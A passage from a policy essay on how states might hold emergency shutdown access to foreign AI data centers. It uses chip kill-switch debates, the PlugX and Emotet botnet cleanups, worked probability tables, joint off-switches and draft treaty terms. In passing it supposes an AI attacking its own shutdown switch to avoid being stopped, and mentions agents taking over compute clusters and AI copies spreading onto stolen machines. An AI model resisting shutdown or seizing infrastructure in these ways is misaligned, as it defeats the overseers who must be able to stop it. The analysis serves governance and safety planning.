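The two motives are also hard to separate because a real fear that foreign chips could be disabled remotely would itself be a good reason to build up Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Industrial policy probably explains why the regulator acted when it did, but the concern also had a basis in the American proposals, which were public. Those proposals made the argument believable, so even an official who cared only about market share would have found it useful.

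### The fear of coercion

One objection critics raise to built-in controls is that the government with access to them could use them to coerce other countries. Kellerman calls tracking and remote disabling "an enormous transfer of power" to the United States. During a trade dispute or a war, a government that depended on American chips might have to consider whether the United States would turn them off.

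He compares this with rumors that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it sells to allies. No such switch exists, but the aircraft need American software updates, maintenance and intelligence data, all of which Washington could withhold. Buyers of AI chips may likewise depend on the maker for software and spare parts. A disabling switch would still be worse for them, because it could stop every chip in a data center at once, while a loss of updates would leave time to adapt.

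Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it would create no kill switch and that its purpose is narrow. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, wanted to be confident that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military. Buyers might also benefit, because Huizenga's amendment asks the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms.

These are reasonable answers about the Act, but they don't help anyone who wants shutdown access, which would need the feature that supporters say the Act leaves out. Some advocates want that feature. The MAIM proposal, for example, suggests that chips could deactivate themselves in an unauthorized place. Kellerman reports that it likens AI chips to weapons of mass destruction, which governments already try to keep from rogue actors. The comparison is a reason for somebody to control the chips, but it doesn't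 explain why a Chinese or European buyer should accept control by the United States alone.

### The fear that someone else takes the switch

The other complaint is that criminals or a third country might steal the means of sending the command, a risk that would remain even if everyone trusted Washington. Reber called a built-in switch "a gift to hackers" and a single point of failure. Someone who steals a foothold, such as an administrator account, can disable one data center or one customer's machines, but someone who obtained the key to a built-in switch might stop every chip of that type in the world. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown would also have a motive to attack the switch.

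Reber listed hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the products that contain Nvidia processors. The danger need not be that broad, because a rule could cover only data-center chips, as the Chip Security Act does. But hospitals and airports also rent computing power from data centers, so limiting the rule this way would not fully protect them.

Opponents point to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting officials read them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Clipper isn't an exact precedent, because it gave the government access to messages, not the power to turn off phones. But it suggests that a government can design such a feature badly and that customers may avoid products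 that include it.

Advocates reply that checking a chip's location is much less dangerous than being able to disable it. A hacker who took over the location checks might learn where chips are or falsify the results, but the chips would keep running. Huizenga's amendment also requires the commerce secretary to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when designing any enhanced mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law still doubts that location checks would work reliably on a large scale, though this objection concerns their usefulness more than their safety.

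For remote disabling, the objection that someone could steal the key has no comparably good answer. Storing the key carefully would lower the risk. Expiring licenses would remove the need for a stop command, but an attacker who took the licensing server offline could still halt every chip awaiting renewal. A state would have to weigh these constant risks against an AI emergency that might never happen.

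### What changes when the buyer knows

If the maker discloses a disabling feature at the time of sale, the host state knows who put it there, which it might not know about a foothold discovered in an AI data center. The feature can also be limited to stopping the chip, so that it can't be used to copy the model, as an unexplained administrator account might be. If the host state's engineers could confirm that limit, they could rule out theft, which they would otherwise suspect first. They would still have to decide whether the feature was meant for sabotage or emergency shutdown, since both would use the same command.

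The H20 dispute suggests that this would not be enough for a rival. The Chinese regulator objected to the possibility that a foreign party could switch off a chip, without claiming to have caught anyone doing so. The evidence is indirect, because Nvidia denied that the H20 had a switch, and a government might be calmer about an acknowledged switch with published rules for its use. But the United States could change or ignore those rules as long as it alone could send the command. Removing that fear would require sharing control with the host state, as a joint off-switch would.

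Buyers who are told about a built-in switch can also refuse the chips, which makes the switch fairer than a foothold but probably much less useful. China could buy from Huawei, or disconnect smuggled American chips from the internet so that no command reached them. The chips that kept a working American switch would mostly be in countries that trusted the United States, and their governments would be among the most likely to shut down a dangerous system when Washington asked. The United States would still have to break into a Chinese AI system to be able to stop it without Beijing's help.

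## PlugX: removing malware from foreign computers with the host state's consent

A government can act on computers abroad without breaking into them if the host state agrees. In 2024, ten countries agreed to a French-led operation that removed PlugX, Chinese espionage software, from machines on their territory. The organizers could already send commands to infected computers in more than 170 countries, but they sought national authorities' approval before removing anything.

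### How a French company got control

Chinese espionage groups have used PlugX since 2008 to explore other people's computers and steal files. In 2020 the group Mustang Panda turned one version into a worm, malware that spreads by itself. This version copies itself from an infected USB flash drive to a computer, and from there to any other drive someone plugs in. It could therefore get into networks with no internet connection and carry files out of them.

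When an infected computer is online, the worm contacts a server for instructions. Mustang Panda had written the server's IP address into the malware, but by September 2023 no server was responding at that address. The French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7. Aimé and Meslay of Sekoia report in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024) that a simple web server they set up there received about 1,000 requests a second.

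Over the next six months, more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries contacted the server, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so on a typical day. Nobody knows how many computers that represents. A home computer may get a new address every few days, which inflates the six-month total, while a whole office may share one address, which lowers the count.

Sekoia could do much more than count infections, because it now had, in effect, Mustang Panda's access to infected machines all over the world. PlugX encrypted its messages with a two-part key. Sekoia could read one part in the malware, and the server supplied the other. The malware could not check who was running the server. As Aimé and Meslay warned, anyone who took over the address or could intercept the traffic could send the infected machines arbitrary commands, including commands to copy or delete files.

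Sekoia controlled the server but still didn't know what the worm was for. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, the company thought it might have been gathering intelligence about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of investment in foreign infrastructure, because many of the most infected countries take part in it. But Sekoia cautioned that the worm had had four years to spread everywhere.

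### The procedure for sovereign disinfection

Sekoia wanted to remove the worm because someone else could take over the infected machines as cheaply as Sekoia had. It found two ways to remove the worm.

The first method used a self-delete command already built into PlugX. The server could trigger it with a single reply, which was the same for every computer. But the command left flash drives infected, so a computer could catch the worm again. The second method took six replies, which installed and ran a small program written by Sekoia. This program also cleaned any infected drive plugged in at the time. It deleted the files the worm had collected and moved the user's own files out of the folder where the worm had hidden them. Aimé and Meslay called this method "very intrusive," and a mistake in the program could have caused people to lose their documents.

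Sekoia didn't use either method on its own authority. It was worried about the legal consequences of changing strangers' computers, and it left the decision to each country's police, cybersecurity agency or computer emergency response team. It called the procedure sovereign disinfection:

1. Sekoia gave a national authority its records of infections in that country.
2. An authority that wanted a cleanup sent back a list of the networks on which Sekoia could act.
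3. Sekoia gave the authority access to the cleanup system for three months.
4. When an infected computer in an approved network contacted the server, the server sent a removal command and logged it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that Sekoia built a website for this in a week. Officials could log in, see infection statistics, and select whole networks or ranges of addresses. The operation mostly used the simpler self-delete command to reduce the risk.

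The list of networks was meant to keep commands from reaching the wrong country. A computer can connect to the internet through another country, for example by satellite, so its IP address may suggest the wrong location. National officials would usually know better than Sekoia which of their country's internet providers served customers abroad. Some errors were still possible, since a traveler can connect to a home network from abroad.

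The procedure also couldn't reach every infection, because the server could only respond to machines that contacted it. That left out computers without an internet connection and flash drives that weren't plugged in. Sekoia concluded, in a report quoted by Paganini (2024) in *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*, that no single command could remove the worm completely. Removal could also destroy evidence, because the files the worm had collected might show investigators what the hackers were looking for.

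The participating countries consented to the removal command, but nobody had asked them about Sekoia's access to the machines. Sekoia had gained that access by buying the address, and it could still have sent commands to machines in countries that never replied. No government appears to have objected publicly. One reason may be that the address was public, so a country that distrusted Sekoia could have told its internet providers to block the address, whereas a host state can't block access it hasn't discovered.

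### How many countries took part

The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation after receiving Sekoia's report, and the cleanup began on July 18, 2024. Europol, the European Union's police agency, offered the method to partner countries. According to The Hacker News' *PlugX Malware* (2024), about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria had benefited from the cleanup by the first announcement.

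Of the more than 170 countries with infections, 34 asked for Sekoia's records, 22 expressed interest in a remote cleanup, and ten went through with one. The server sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 addresses, about 11 per address. Neither figure equals the number of computers cleaned, because several computers can share an address and a flash drive can infect the same computer repeatedly.

Sekoia wasn't surprised that the number of addresses was small. In a December 2024 update quoted by The Hacker News, the company wrote that the countries asking for help "were not the most infected ones," and that some had approved only particular networks or addresses. In a one-day sample reported by The Record, the countries with the most infections included Nigeria, India, Iran and Indonesia. A badly affected country might not have taken part because it had no suitable law, too few staff, or no wish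 to let a French company's server send commands to its computers. Iran also had little reason to trust a Western police operation.

More than three times as many countries wanted the records as carried out the remote cleanup. Some may have used the records to find and clean the machines themselves. In an AI emergency, a host state might likewise want evidence that a system was dangerous without wanting a foreigner to switch it off.

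### The American warrants

A federal court authorized the American part of the cleanup. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, sworn by an FBI agent in December 2024, describes the procedure. French police had already gained access to the server. When an infected computer contacted it, the FBI and the French police would have the server request the computer's address from the malware. If the address was American, the server would send the self-delete command.

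PlugX would then delete its files and the settings that started it with Windows, write a temporary script, and stop running. The script would delete the program, its folder and finally itself. The FBI had tested the command and told the court that it didn't affect legitimate files or send back any of their contents. The warrant allowed agents to carry out only this operation, for 14 days at a time.

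The first of nine warrants dates from August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. Later that month, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but because a computer's address can change, these figures don't show what share of infected machines the FBI missed. It is unclear whether the United States is one of the ten countries in Sekoia's total.

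The FBI asked a judge, not the owners of the American computers, for permission to remove the malware, and notified the owners afterwards through their internet providers. In its affidavit, the FBI argued that telling them sooner might alert the hackers, who could then change the malware. This was a weak reason, since Sekoia had explained the removal method at a conference in April and the French authorities had announced their cleanup in July.

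A state can therefore consent to changes on privately owned computers without the owners' consent. An American judge allowed thousands of such computers to be changed by commands from a server that French police could access. If its laws permitted, a government could similarly let a foreign state shut down an AI system over the objections of the company running it. The shutdown would then not be an intrusion against the host state, though the company might still consider it an intrusion.

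### Emotet and the countries nobody asked

In 2021, police removed malware called Emotet from computers around the world without asking each country first. Criminals used Emotet, which spread through email, to install other malware such as ransomware. Police from Germany and seven other countries took over its servers on January 26, according to *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram 2022), a talk by a Frankfurt prosecutor.

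The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign police working with the FBI replaced the malware on Emotet servers in their own jurisdictions with a file they had made. Infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere" would then download the file as a routine Emotet update. The file cut each computer's connection to the criminals but left in place any other malware that Emotet had already installed. Bertram recounts that on April 25 the file stopped Emotet from running or restarting. Nine days earlier, German police had published a signature to help people find and clean infected machines.

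The operation was much larger than the PlugX cleanup. Police had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number affected by the April removal at roughly one million. Bertram's figure of more than 50,000 covers only systems that police had redirected to a server for collecting evidence. Police could reach so many machines partly because they apparently let any infected computer that fetched the update get the file, whatever country it was in.

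The legal arrangements mainly concerned the criminals' servers. Bertram describes a German "hybrid" order that combined seizure with technical measures and extended to systems discovered later. Her office also requested legal assistance from Ukraine, Lithuania and the Netherlands, and a new Dutch law allowed police hacking. Neither the order nor these arrangements with other countries could provide the consent of a country that took no part in the operation.

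AUSCERT, an Australian computer emergency response team, warned at the time that changing software without the owner's consent might break the law in some places, and that Emotet had spread beyond the countries that had agreed to the action. It also told technical staff to be ready for calls if the uninstaller caused trouble. Culafi, in *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, quotes the security company Malwarebytes calling it a "thorny topic" to send code through a botnet, even with good intentions. Malwarebytes also noticed that the American affidavit was carefully worded to say that foreign agents, not the FBI, had replaced the file.

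In Germany, critics who welcomed the result argued that the federal police had probably exceeded their powers. A later bill published by the Bundestag would give the federal police forces clear powers to repel cyberattacks, which suggests their earlier powers were at least uncertain.

The police intended the file to change computers abroad, and it did, though they could reasonably describe the technique as changing only servers they lawfully controlled, from which infected computers then downloaded the file. The African Union's position is that any unauthorized access to computers on another state's territory is unlawful, so the operation would be hard to defend in an African country that hadn't agreed to it. Governments seem to have tolerated it mainly because none wanted to keep Emotet.

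### What carries over to an AI shutdown

The PlugX cleanup shows that a foreigner can hold dangerous access and still give a host state good reason to believe the access has a harmless purpose. National authorities knew who would send the command, which networks would receive it and when the permission would end. They could also have tested Sekoia's account by infecting a spare computer, recording the server's reply and decoding it, because the company had publicly explained the encryption.

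That test would have shown only what the server sent to the spare computer, and the server's operator could have sent something different to a ministry. A host state that examined a command to halt jobs in its AI data center would have the same problem, because the access holder could send a different command through the same account.

PlugX was also easy to give up because the computers' owners didn't want it, and even Mustang Panda had stopped using the address that controlled it. Botnets that someone still wants are harder to remove. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, while the FBI was disabling another botnet, used by Chinese state hackers, someone tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic. The attempt failed, but the owner of an advanced AI system would have far more to lose and could refuse consent.

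The PlugX operation also had plenty of time. Sekoia bought the address ten months before the French cleanup began, and the removals then went on for months. States facing an AI emergency would probably have to act much faster. They could save some time by agreeing beforehand on which data centers to include and which command to send, as participating countries did with their lists of networks. But they would be agreeing to the shutdown of systems they valued, under conditions that might be hard to define.

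PlugX is a closer comparison for an AI system that has copied itself onto stolen machines in many countries. The machines' owners would not want the copies there, and most host states would presumably welcome their removal. Governments could divide the work by territory, each approving commands for its own networks, but they would still need a way to reach the copies. PlugX contacted a fixed address, accepted commands from whoever controlled it, and had a built-in command to delete itself. A capable AI system would probably lack these features, and it might change its behavior after the first removals.

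How Sekoia got in may be the most worrying part of the case for a state considering secret shutdown access. Mustang Panda's malware kept working after the group stopped using it, and Sekoia, an outsider, gained control of it for $7. Better encryption would have made that much harder. But a state that planted access in a foreign data center and later neglected it could still leave a way in for a criminal or another government, and the host state would have no reason to believe that anyone but the first state was responsible for what the intruder did.

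## What the cases share, and what would let a host state tell shutdown access from attack access

The PlugX cleanup is the only case in which host states, ten of them, agreed to let a foreigner send commands to computers on their territory. The table lists the purposes that the access holder or its officials gave, sometimes only in documents or interviews that they never expected the host state to see.

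| Case | Stated purpose | Secrecy | Who controls the access | What else it permits | How the host state reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volt Typhoon** | None. Beijing denies that the footholds are Chinese. | Hidden until investigators found them | The hackers alone | Spying on the victims as well as disrupting them | Public blame, cleanups at home, warnings to utilities |
| **Chinese hackers' computers** | To learn whom the hackers would attack next | Hidden until a leak | The NSA alone | Erasing the machines, or attacks that seem to come from China | None reported |
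| **Nitro Zeus** | To have an option short of full-scale war with Iran | Hidden until press reports | The United States alone | Spying, or an attack in peacetime | None reported |
| **Russia's power grid** | To warn Moscow and prepare for a major conflict | Partly revealed | The United States alone | A blackout in peacetime | Mild public statements |
| **MAIM (a proposal)** | To stop AI projects that a state finds intolerable | Public threats, hidden footholds | Each state alone | Theft of models | Untried with AI |
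| **Nuclear command wargame** | To stop a neighbor's nuclear launch | Hidden, though the vulnerable teams knew of it | One team alone | A first strike | Mostly caution, with some riskier launch arrangements |
| **H20 chips** | None. Nvidia denies that a switch exists. | Hidden, according to the accusation | The maker or its government, if a switch exists | Coercion of any buyer | A summons to the maker |
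| **PlugX cleanup** | To remove malware | Open to the participating states | A French company and French police, within limits that each host state set | Copying or deleting files | Ten countries agreed |

The stated purposes vary widely, but in every row the access would also allow something the host state has good reason to fear.

PlugX, in the last row, differed from the secret cases in three ways. The organizers were open about what they were doing, the host states set the limits, and nobody wanted to keep the malware. A single case can't show which of these made the access acceptable, though the H20 dispute suggests that openness alone would not be enough for a rival. The table also leaves out any access that a host state never found or quietly accepted, and there could be a lot of it.

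### How far evidence could move a host state

Suppose investigators have found the unexplained administrator account in their AI data center. They think there is a 60% chance it is for espionage, a 35% chance it is for an attack, and a 5% chance it is for an emergency shutdown. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Espionage | Attack | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting belief** | 60% | 35% | 5% |
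| Chance of finding no copied data | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Belief after that finding** | 16% | 74% | 11% |
| Chance of a private assurance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Belief after the assurance** | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Chance of advance notice with joint control instead | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| **Belief after notice and joint control** | 7% | 31% | 62% |

The investigators first look for copied data and find none. They give this result a 0.1 chance if the account is for espionage, because a spy would usually have copied something, and a 0.8 chance under either of the other explanations. They multiply each starting probability by the matching chance to get 0.06, 0.28 and 0.04, then divide each by the total, 0.38, to get about 16%, 74% and 11% (rounding makes the sum 101%).

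The result more than doubles the host state's belief in an attack, even though it sounds like good news. Belief in an emergency shutdown rises by the same factor, but only because espionage has become less likely. An attack is still seven times as likely as a shutdown, as it was before the search, because the finding is equally likely under either explanation.

Deleted logs would weaken even this evidence. If a careful spy could have erased the signs of copying, the investigators might estimate a 0.5 chance of this finding under espionage. Their estimates would then be about 48% for espionage, 45% for attack and 6% for shutdown, close to where they started.

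Next, the access holder privately assures the host state that the account is only for emergencies. An honest holder would very probably say this (0.9), but so would many spies and attackers (0.6), because they lose nothing by saying it. The host state's estimate that the access is meant for shutdown rises from 11% to 15%.

Suppose that, instead of giving this assurance, the holder had told the host state about the access before anyone found it and had arranged that neither government could use it alone. The investigators estimate the probability of this at 0.05 for a spy or an attacker and 0.7 for an honest holder. Their belief that the access is meant for shutdown then reaches 62%. An honest holder is less likely to offer joint control than to give a private assurance, but joint control is more persuasive because so few dishonest holders would accept it.

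The answer depends heavily on the probability the host state initially gives to shutdown as the purpose of the access. If that probability were 1%, with the rest divided between espionage and attack in the same proportion as before, joint control would raise it to only about 24%. If it were 20%, joint control would raise it to 89%. Shutdown becomes more likely than not only if the initial probability is above about 3% with joint control, or about 23% with a private assurance. Two governments could therefore receive the same offer and reach opposite conclusions. No state is known to have acknowledged keeping access for AI shutdown, so even an initial probability of 5% may be too high.

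The 0.05 chance that an attacker would offer joint control could also rise. Once governments know that such an offer is persuasive, an attacker might share one account while hiding another. If the chance rose to 0.2, the final estimate would be about 32% for a shutdown and 64% for an attack.

### What belief cannot repair

Even if the host state became certain that the access was for emergencies, it would know only the holder's present plans. The foreign account would still be in the data center, and the people who control it could change its purpose in an afternoon without making any visible change in the host state's network.

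A new government is the obvious cause of such a change. When President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he said that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant it warmly, but a host state would worry about the condition. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that shifting politics in Washington, new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations.

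A crisis can have the same effect without a change of government. In the nuclear command wargame, most teams that held secret access used it once the neighbor invaded. Officials who plant a foothold for an AI emergency could be honest about its purpose and still use it later in a war.

The host state can change the meaning of the access too, for example by later moving military work onto the same machines.

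Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a new government or a crisis changes what the access is used for. The chance that it still has its original purpose after five years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. A host state that was initially 62% sure the access was for shutdown would, with no further evidence, be only about 37% sure five years later. The holder could repeat its assurance every year, but an official can't honestly promise what a successor will do. To reassure the host state for longer, the holder would have to give up some of its ability to act.

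### Three tests for a safeguard

Any measure meant to distinguish shutdown access from attack access has to meet three conflicting requirements. An attacker shouldn't be able to imitate it easily. It should still protect the host state after the access holder's intentions change. And it should stop the AI system when the host state refuses to act or has lost control of the system.

| Measure | Could an attacker imitate it? | Does it survive a change of intent? | If the host state refuses | If the host state has lost control |
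|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access limited to cutting power** | Easily | Only in part. The holder still couldn't steal the model. | Works, if it also stops the backup supply | Works while the system stays in the building |
| **Advance declaration** | Easily, if it is vague | No | Invites the host state to remove the access | The host state might leave the access in place |
| **Joint off-switch that needs both states** | With difficulty | Mostly | Fails | Works, if the system can't block it |
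| **Incident channel** | Easily | The channel might, but promises made through it don't | Stops nothing | Helps people find the problem and ask for help |
| **No standing access** | Easily, because nobody can check | Better than the others | Leaves slower or more violent options | Depends on help arranged in advance |

### Access that can only cut the power

If the host state could confirm that the holder could only cut the power, it could rule out espionage, because the holder couldn't steal the model. But an attacker preparing for the first day of a war would want exactly this kind of access, so the host state would worry more about an attack. Removing espionage from the starting odds in the example leaves 35 points for attack and 5 for shutdown, which raises the host state's belief in an attack to about 88%.

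The limit would also be hard to confirm. An intruder with access to the computer that controls the breakers could add other software or look for a route to other machines. A relay wired only to open one breaker would be more convincing, but engineers would have to know it was there and be able to examine it, so the access would no longer be secret.

This measure does well on the last test because it doesn't need the host state's cooperation and an AI system can't run without electricity. But large data centers usually have batteries and generators that take over when the outside supply fails, so the access would have to cover those too.

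### Declaring the access in advance

The holder could publish the conditions under which it would use its access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, divides the problems of AI strategy into "tame" technical ones and "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and tend to produce new difficulties when someone tries to solve them. It classes preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers as tame, and defining thresholds and signaling intent as wicked. That division seems right, because a state could spend years getting better at breaking into data centers without getting better at explaining its reasons for doing so.

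A vague declaration is weak evidence of the holder's intent, because an attacker would sign it too. A specific one is somewhat better. The holder might declare that it would use its access only after telling the host state which system it considered dangerous and waiting six hours for a reply. An attacker would dislike that rule because the warning would remove the surprise, and anyone could later check whether the holder had followed it. But the host state could use the six hours, or the years between the declaration and the warning, to find and close the account the holder would use.

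A later government could also withdraw the declaration with a single announcement, or keep it in force and ignore it.

### Two kinds of joint off-switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. These include monitoring and enforcement, so the term covers much more than a device for stopping one system. They judge the risk of war to be low if states build such a switch and high if states rely on threats of sabotage.

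Two governments could share control of a shutdown switch by requiring both to agree or by letting either use it alone. Suppose each government would choose to shut the system down in 90% of real emergencies and 5% of false alarms, and that they decide independently.

| | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms that cause a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Both must agree** | 81% | 0.25% |
| **Either can act alone** | 99% | About 10% |

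In practice the host state would probably be more reluctant to use its key, since the system is its own. If it did so in only half of real emergencies, the two-key switch would stop 45% of them and the other design would stop 95%.

The two-key switch is the one that reassures the host state, because a new government abroad couldn't use it against the data center in a trade dispute or a war without the host's key. But the switch also doesn't work if the host state refuses to use its key, which is the main situation in which anyone would want secret access. It could still help a host state that had lost control of the system and wanted it stopped, if the system couldn't reach the switch. But that state could usually cut the power itself, so requiring both keys would only add the need for a foreign government's consent, unless the arrangement let the foreign government act in an emergency when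 the host state's own controls had failed.

If either government can act alone, it can use the switch even when the other refuses, but it can also use it to coerce the other. The host state would at least know about the switch, and if each government held one over the other's data centers, fear of losing its own might restrain each of them. That restraint would be weaker in a crisis if one side believed it could prevent a response by shutting down the other's machines first.

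An attacker would find it hard to use either design as cover but could still hide a second foothold elsewhere. Building a joint switch would give foreign engineers a close look at the site's power, cooling and networks, so a spy might support the project for that reason alone.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would allow

MIRI, the institute whose researchers doubted that MAIM would work, has drafted a treaty that contains something like a joint off-switch. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored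 facility. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement.

The verification methods in Article VII of the draft include chip features for "remote deactivation", which would let the council disable chips whose compliance nobody can verify, without having to prove that an AI system was dangerous. This partly addresses the problem of an uncooperative host state, since a government that kept inspectors out could lose the use of its chips.

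Under the draft, inspectors can demand access to a suspected site only if the council reaches consensus. If deactivation also needed consensus, the United States and China could each veto the shutdown of its own data centers. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners get around remote monitoring. Until better technology exists, they would rely on inspectors at the site or keep the chips switched off.

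Article XII of the draft also lets a state act without the council's prior approval. A party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions," which include cyber operations to sabotage the work, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, these are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The acting state must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, at the start "or as soon as security permits." Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as provocative, and the council reviews it afterwards.

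This would give a host state more than it got in any of the secret cases, because a public statement creates a commitment that others can check. But the statement comes with the payload or after it. Article XII doesn't say whether a party may plant footholds beforehand, and a party that expected to use cyber sabotage at short notice would probably want to. A host state that found a foothold before the payload arrived would have no statement explaining what it was for.

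Another clause, Article X, could make the discovery more contentious. It forbids parties to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, a treaty term that covers satellites and the interception of signals. An access holder might claim that a foothold it used to monitor an AI project is also protected, so removing it would break the agreement. The host state could reply that the article protects only methods consistent with international law. Governments disagree about whether dormant access is lawful, so the dispute could be prolonged.

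The ordinary procedure would be slow in an emergency. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed much less than 36 hours to take control of several clusters. Scher and colleagues would let states skip the earlier steps when time is short, but the fastest decisions would then get the least scrutiny before anyone acted on them.

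The draft addresses changes of government more seriously than most of the other proposals. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and other parties may still act against it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues admit this is hard to enforce and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions.

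The notes for the draft suggest two stronger arrangements that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install "mutual killswitches" that let either permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Or every new chip could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Both arrangements would let one government act alone, so they would work even if another government refused to cooperate. But if a government used a killswitch by mistake, the shutdown would be permanent, while a government that withheld approval by mistake could grant it again.

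### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have publicly agreed on only one of the five measures, a way to talk. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On September 25, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents," where "SI" stands for "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. China's State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents" the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements. The governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to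 set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

The channel was still under development on November 12. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes it as a direct line for serious incidents involving each country's own models. A dormant foothold might not qualify, because no model has gone wrong. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the September announcement didn't settle what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. He asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash would count.

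The same article quotes a researcher, Christopher LaRoche, who thought a hotline could be "a step in the right direction." But he wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the other country, it was unclear how either government would show that it wasn't attacking deliberately. A text published by Tsinghua University's CISS, a research center in Beijing, similarly warns that rivals could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation.

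A phone call does not solve LaRoche's problem, because an attacker can make the same call. If the access holder says only that its foothold is harmless, it is giving the host state the same private assurance as in the worked example. The call would be more informative if the holder disclosed something an attacker would rather keep secret, such as the location of its other footholds. Even then, the host state couldn't be sure the list was complete.

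The channel would be more useful when a host state has lost control of an AI system and doesn't know it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents much earlier if it had understood what they were doing. A foreign government that saw the agents arrive in its networks could call and describe them without access to the company's machines. The host state could check the warning against its own records, so it wouldn't have to trust the caller much.

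The agreements between the two leaders since September are even less definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control."

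If Bessent's account is right, the understanding wouldn't rule out shutdown access, or even sabotage, as long as a person gave the order. It might rule out a payload that fired automatically when monitoring software flagged a foreign AI system as escaped. That restriction would be useful, because a false alarm could trigger an automatic payload before anyone used the hotline.

Trump also said on November 20 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details about them or when negotiations would take place. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

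The channel's survival through a change of government may depend on the officials below the presidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and get decisions carried out. These agencies could also rehearse, and might agree in advance on what each would say and do if one found the other's foothold in an AI data center. Neither government's announcement mentions that case.

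### Keeping no standing access

A state could also decide to stay out of foreign AI data centers altogether and publicly promise to do so. It couldn't prove that it had kept the promise, and an attacker would make the same one. But if the host state later found the first state's foothold, it could reject the best excuse, that this was honest emergency access, because the first state had said that it kept none.

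This measure is also the most reliable if intentions change, because a new government that wanted to disable the data center would have to break in first, and the host state might notice.

The state could prepare without access to a foreign network. Smith and colleagues found that players in RAND's exercise on a rogue AI wanted faster analysis of attacks, sturdier infrastructure at home and a detailed response plan. The state could also agree with possible host states on whom to call and which machines the hosts would switch off. Those arrangements might be enough if a host state lost control of an AI system and wanted help.

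They would not be enough if the host state refused to act. The remaining options would be persuasion, sanctions, a hurried break-in or missiles, and a confined system might spread before any of them worked. This is a disadvantage of having no standing access, but it is smaller than it appears, because a secret foothold would help only if the system was still confined, the host state wouldn't stop the system, the holder knew which machines to disable, the foothold still worked, and the command did what the holder expected. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of holding, all five would hold in about 3% of emergencies.

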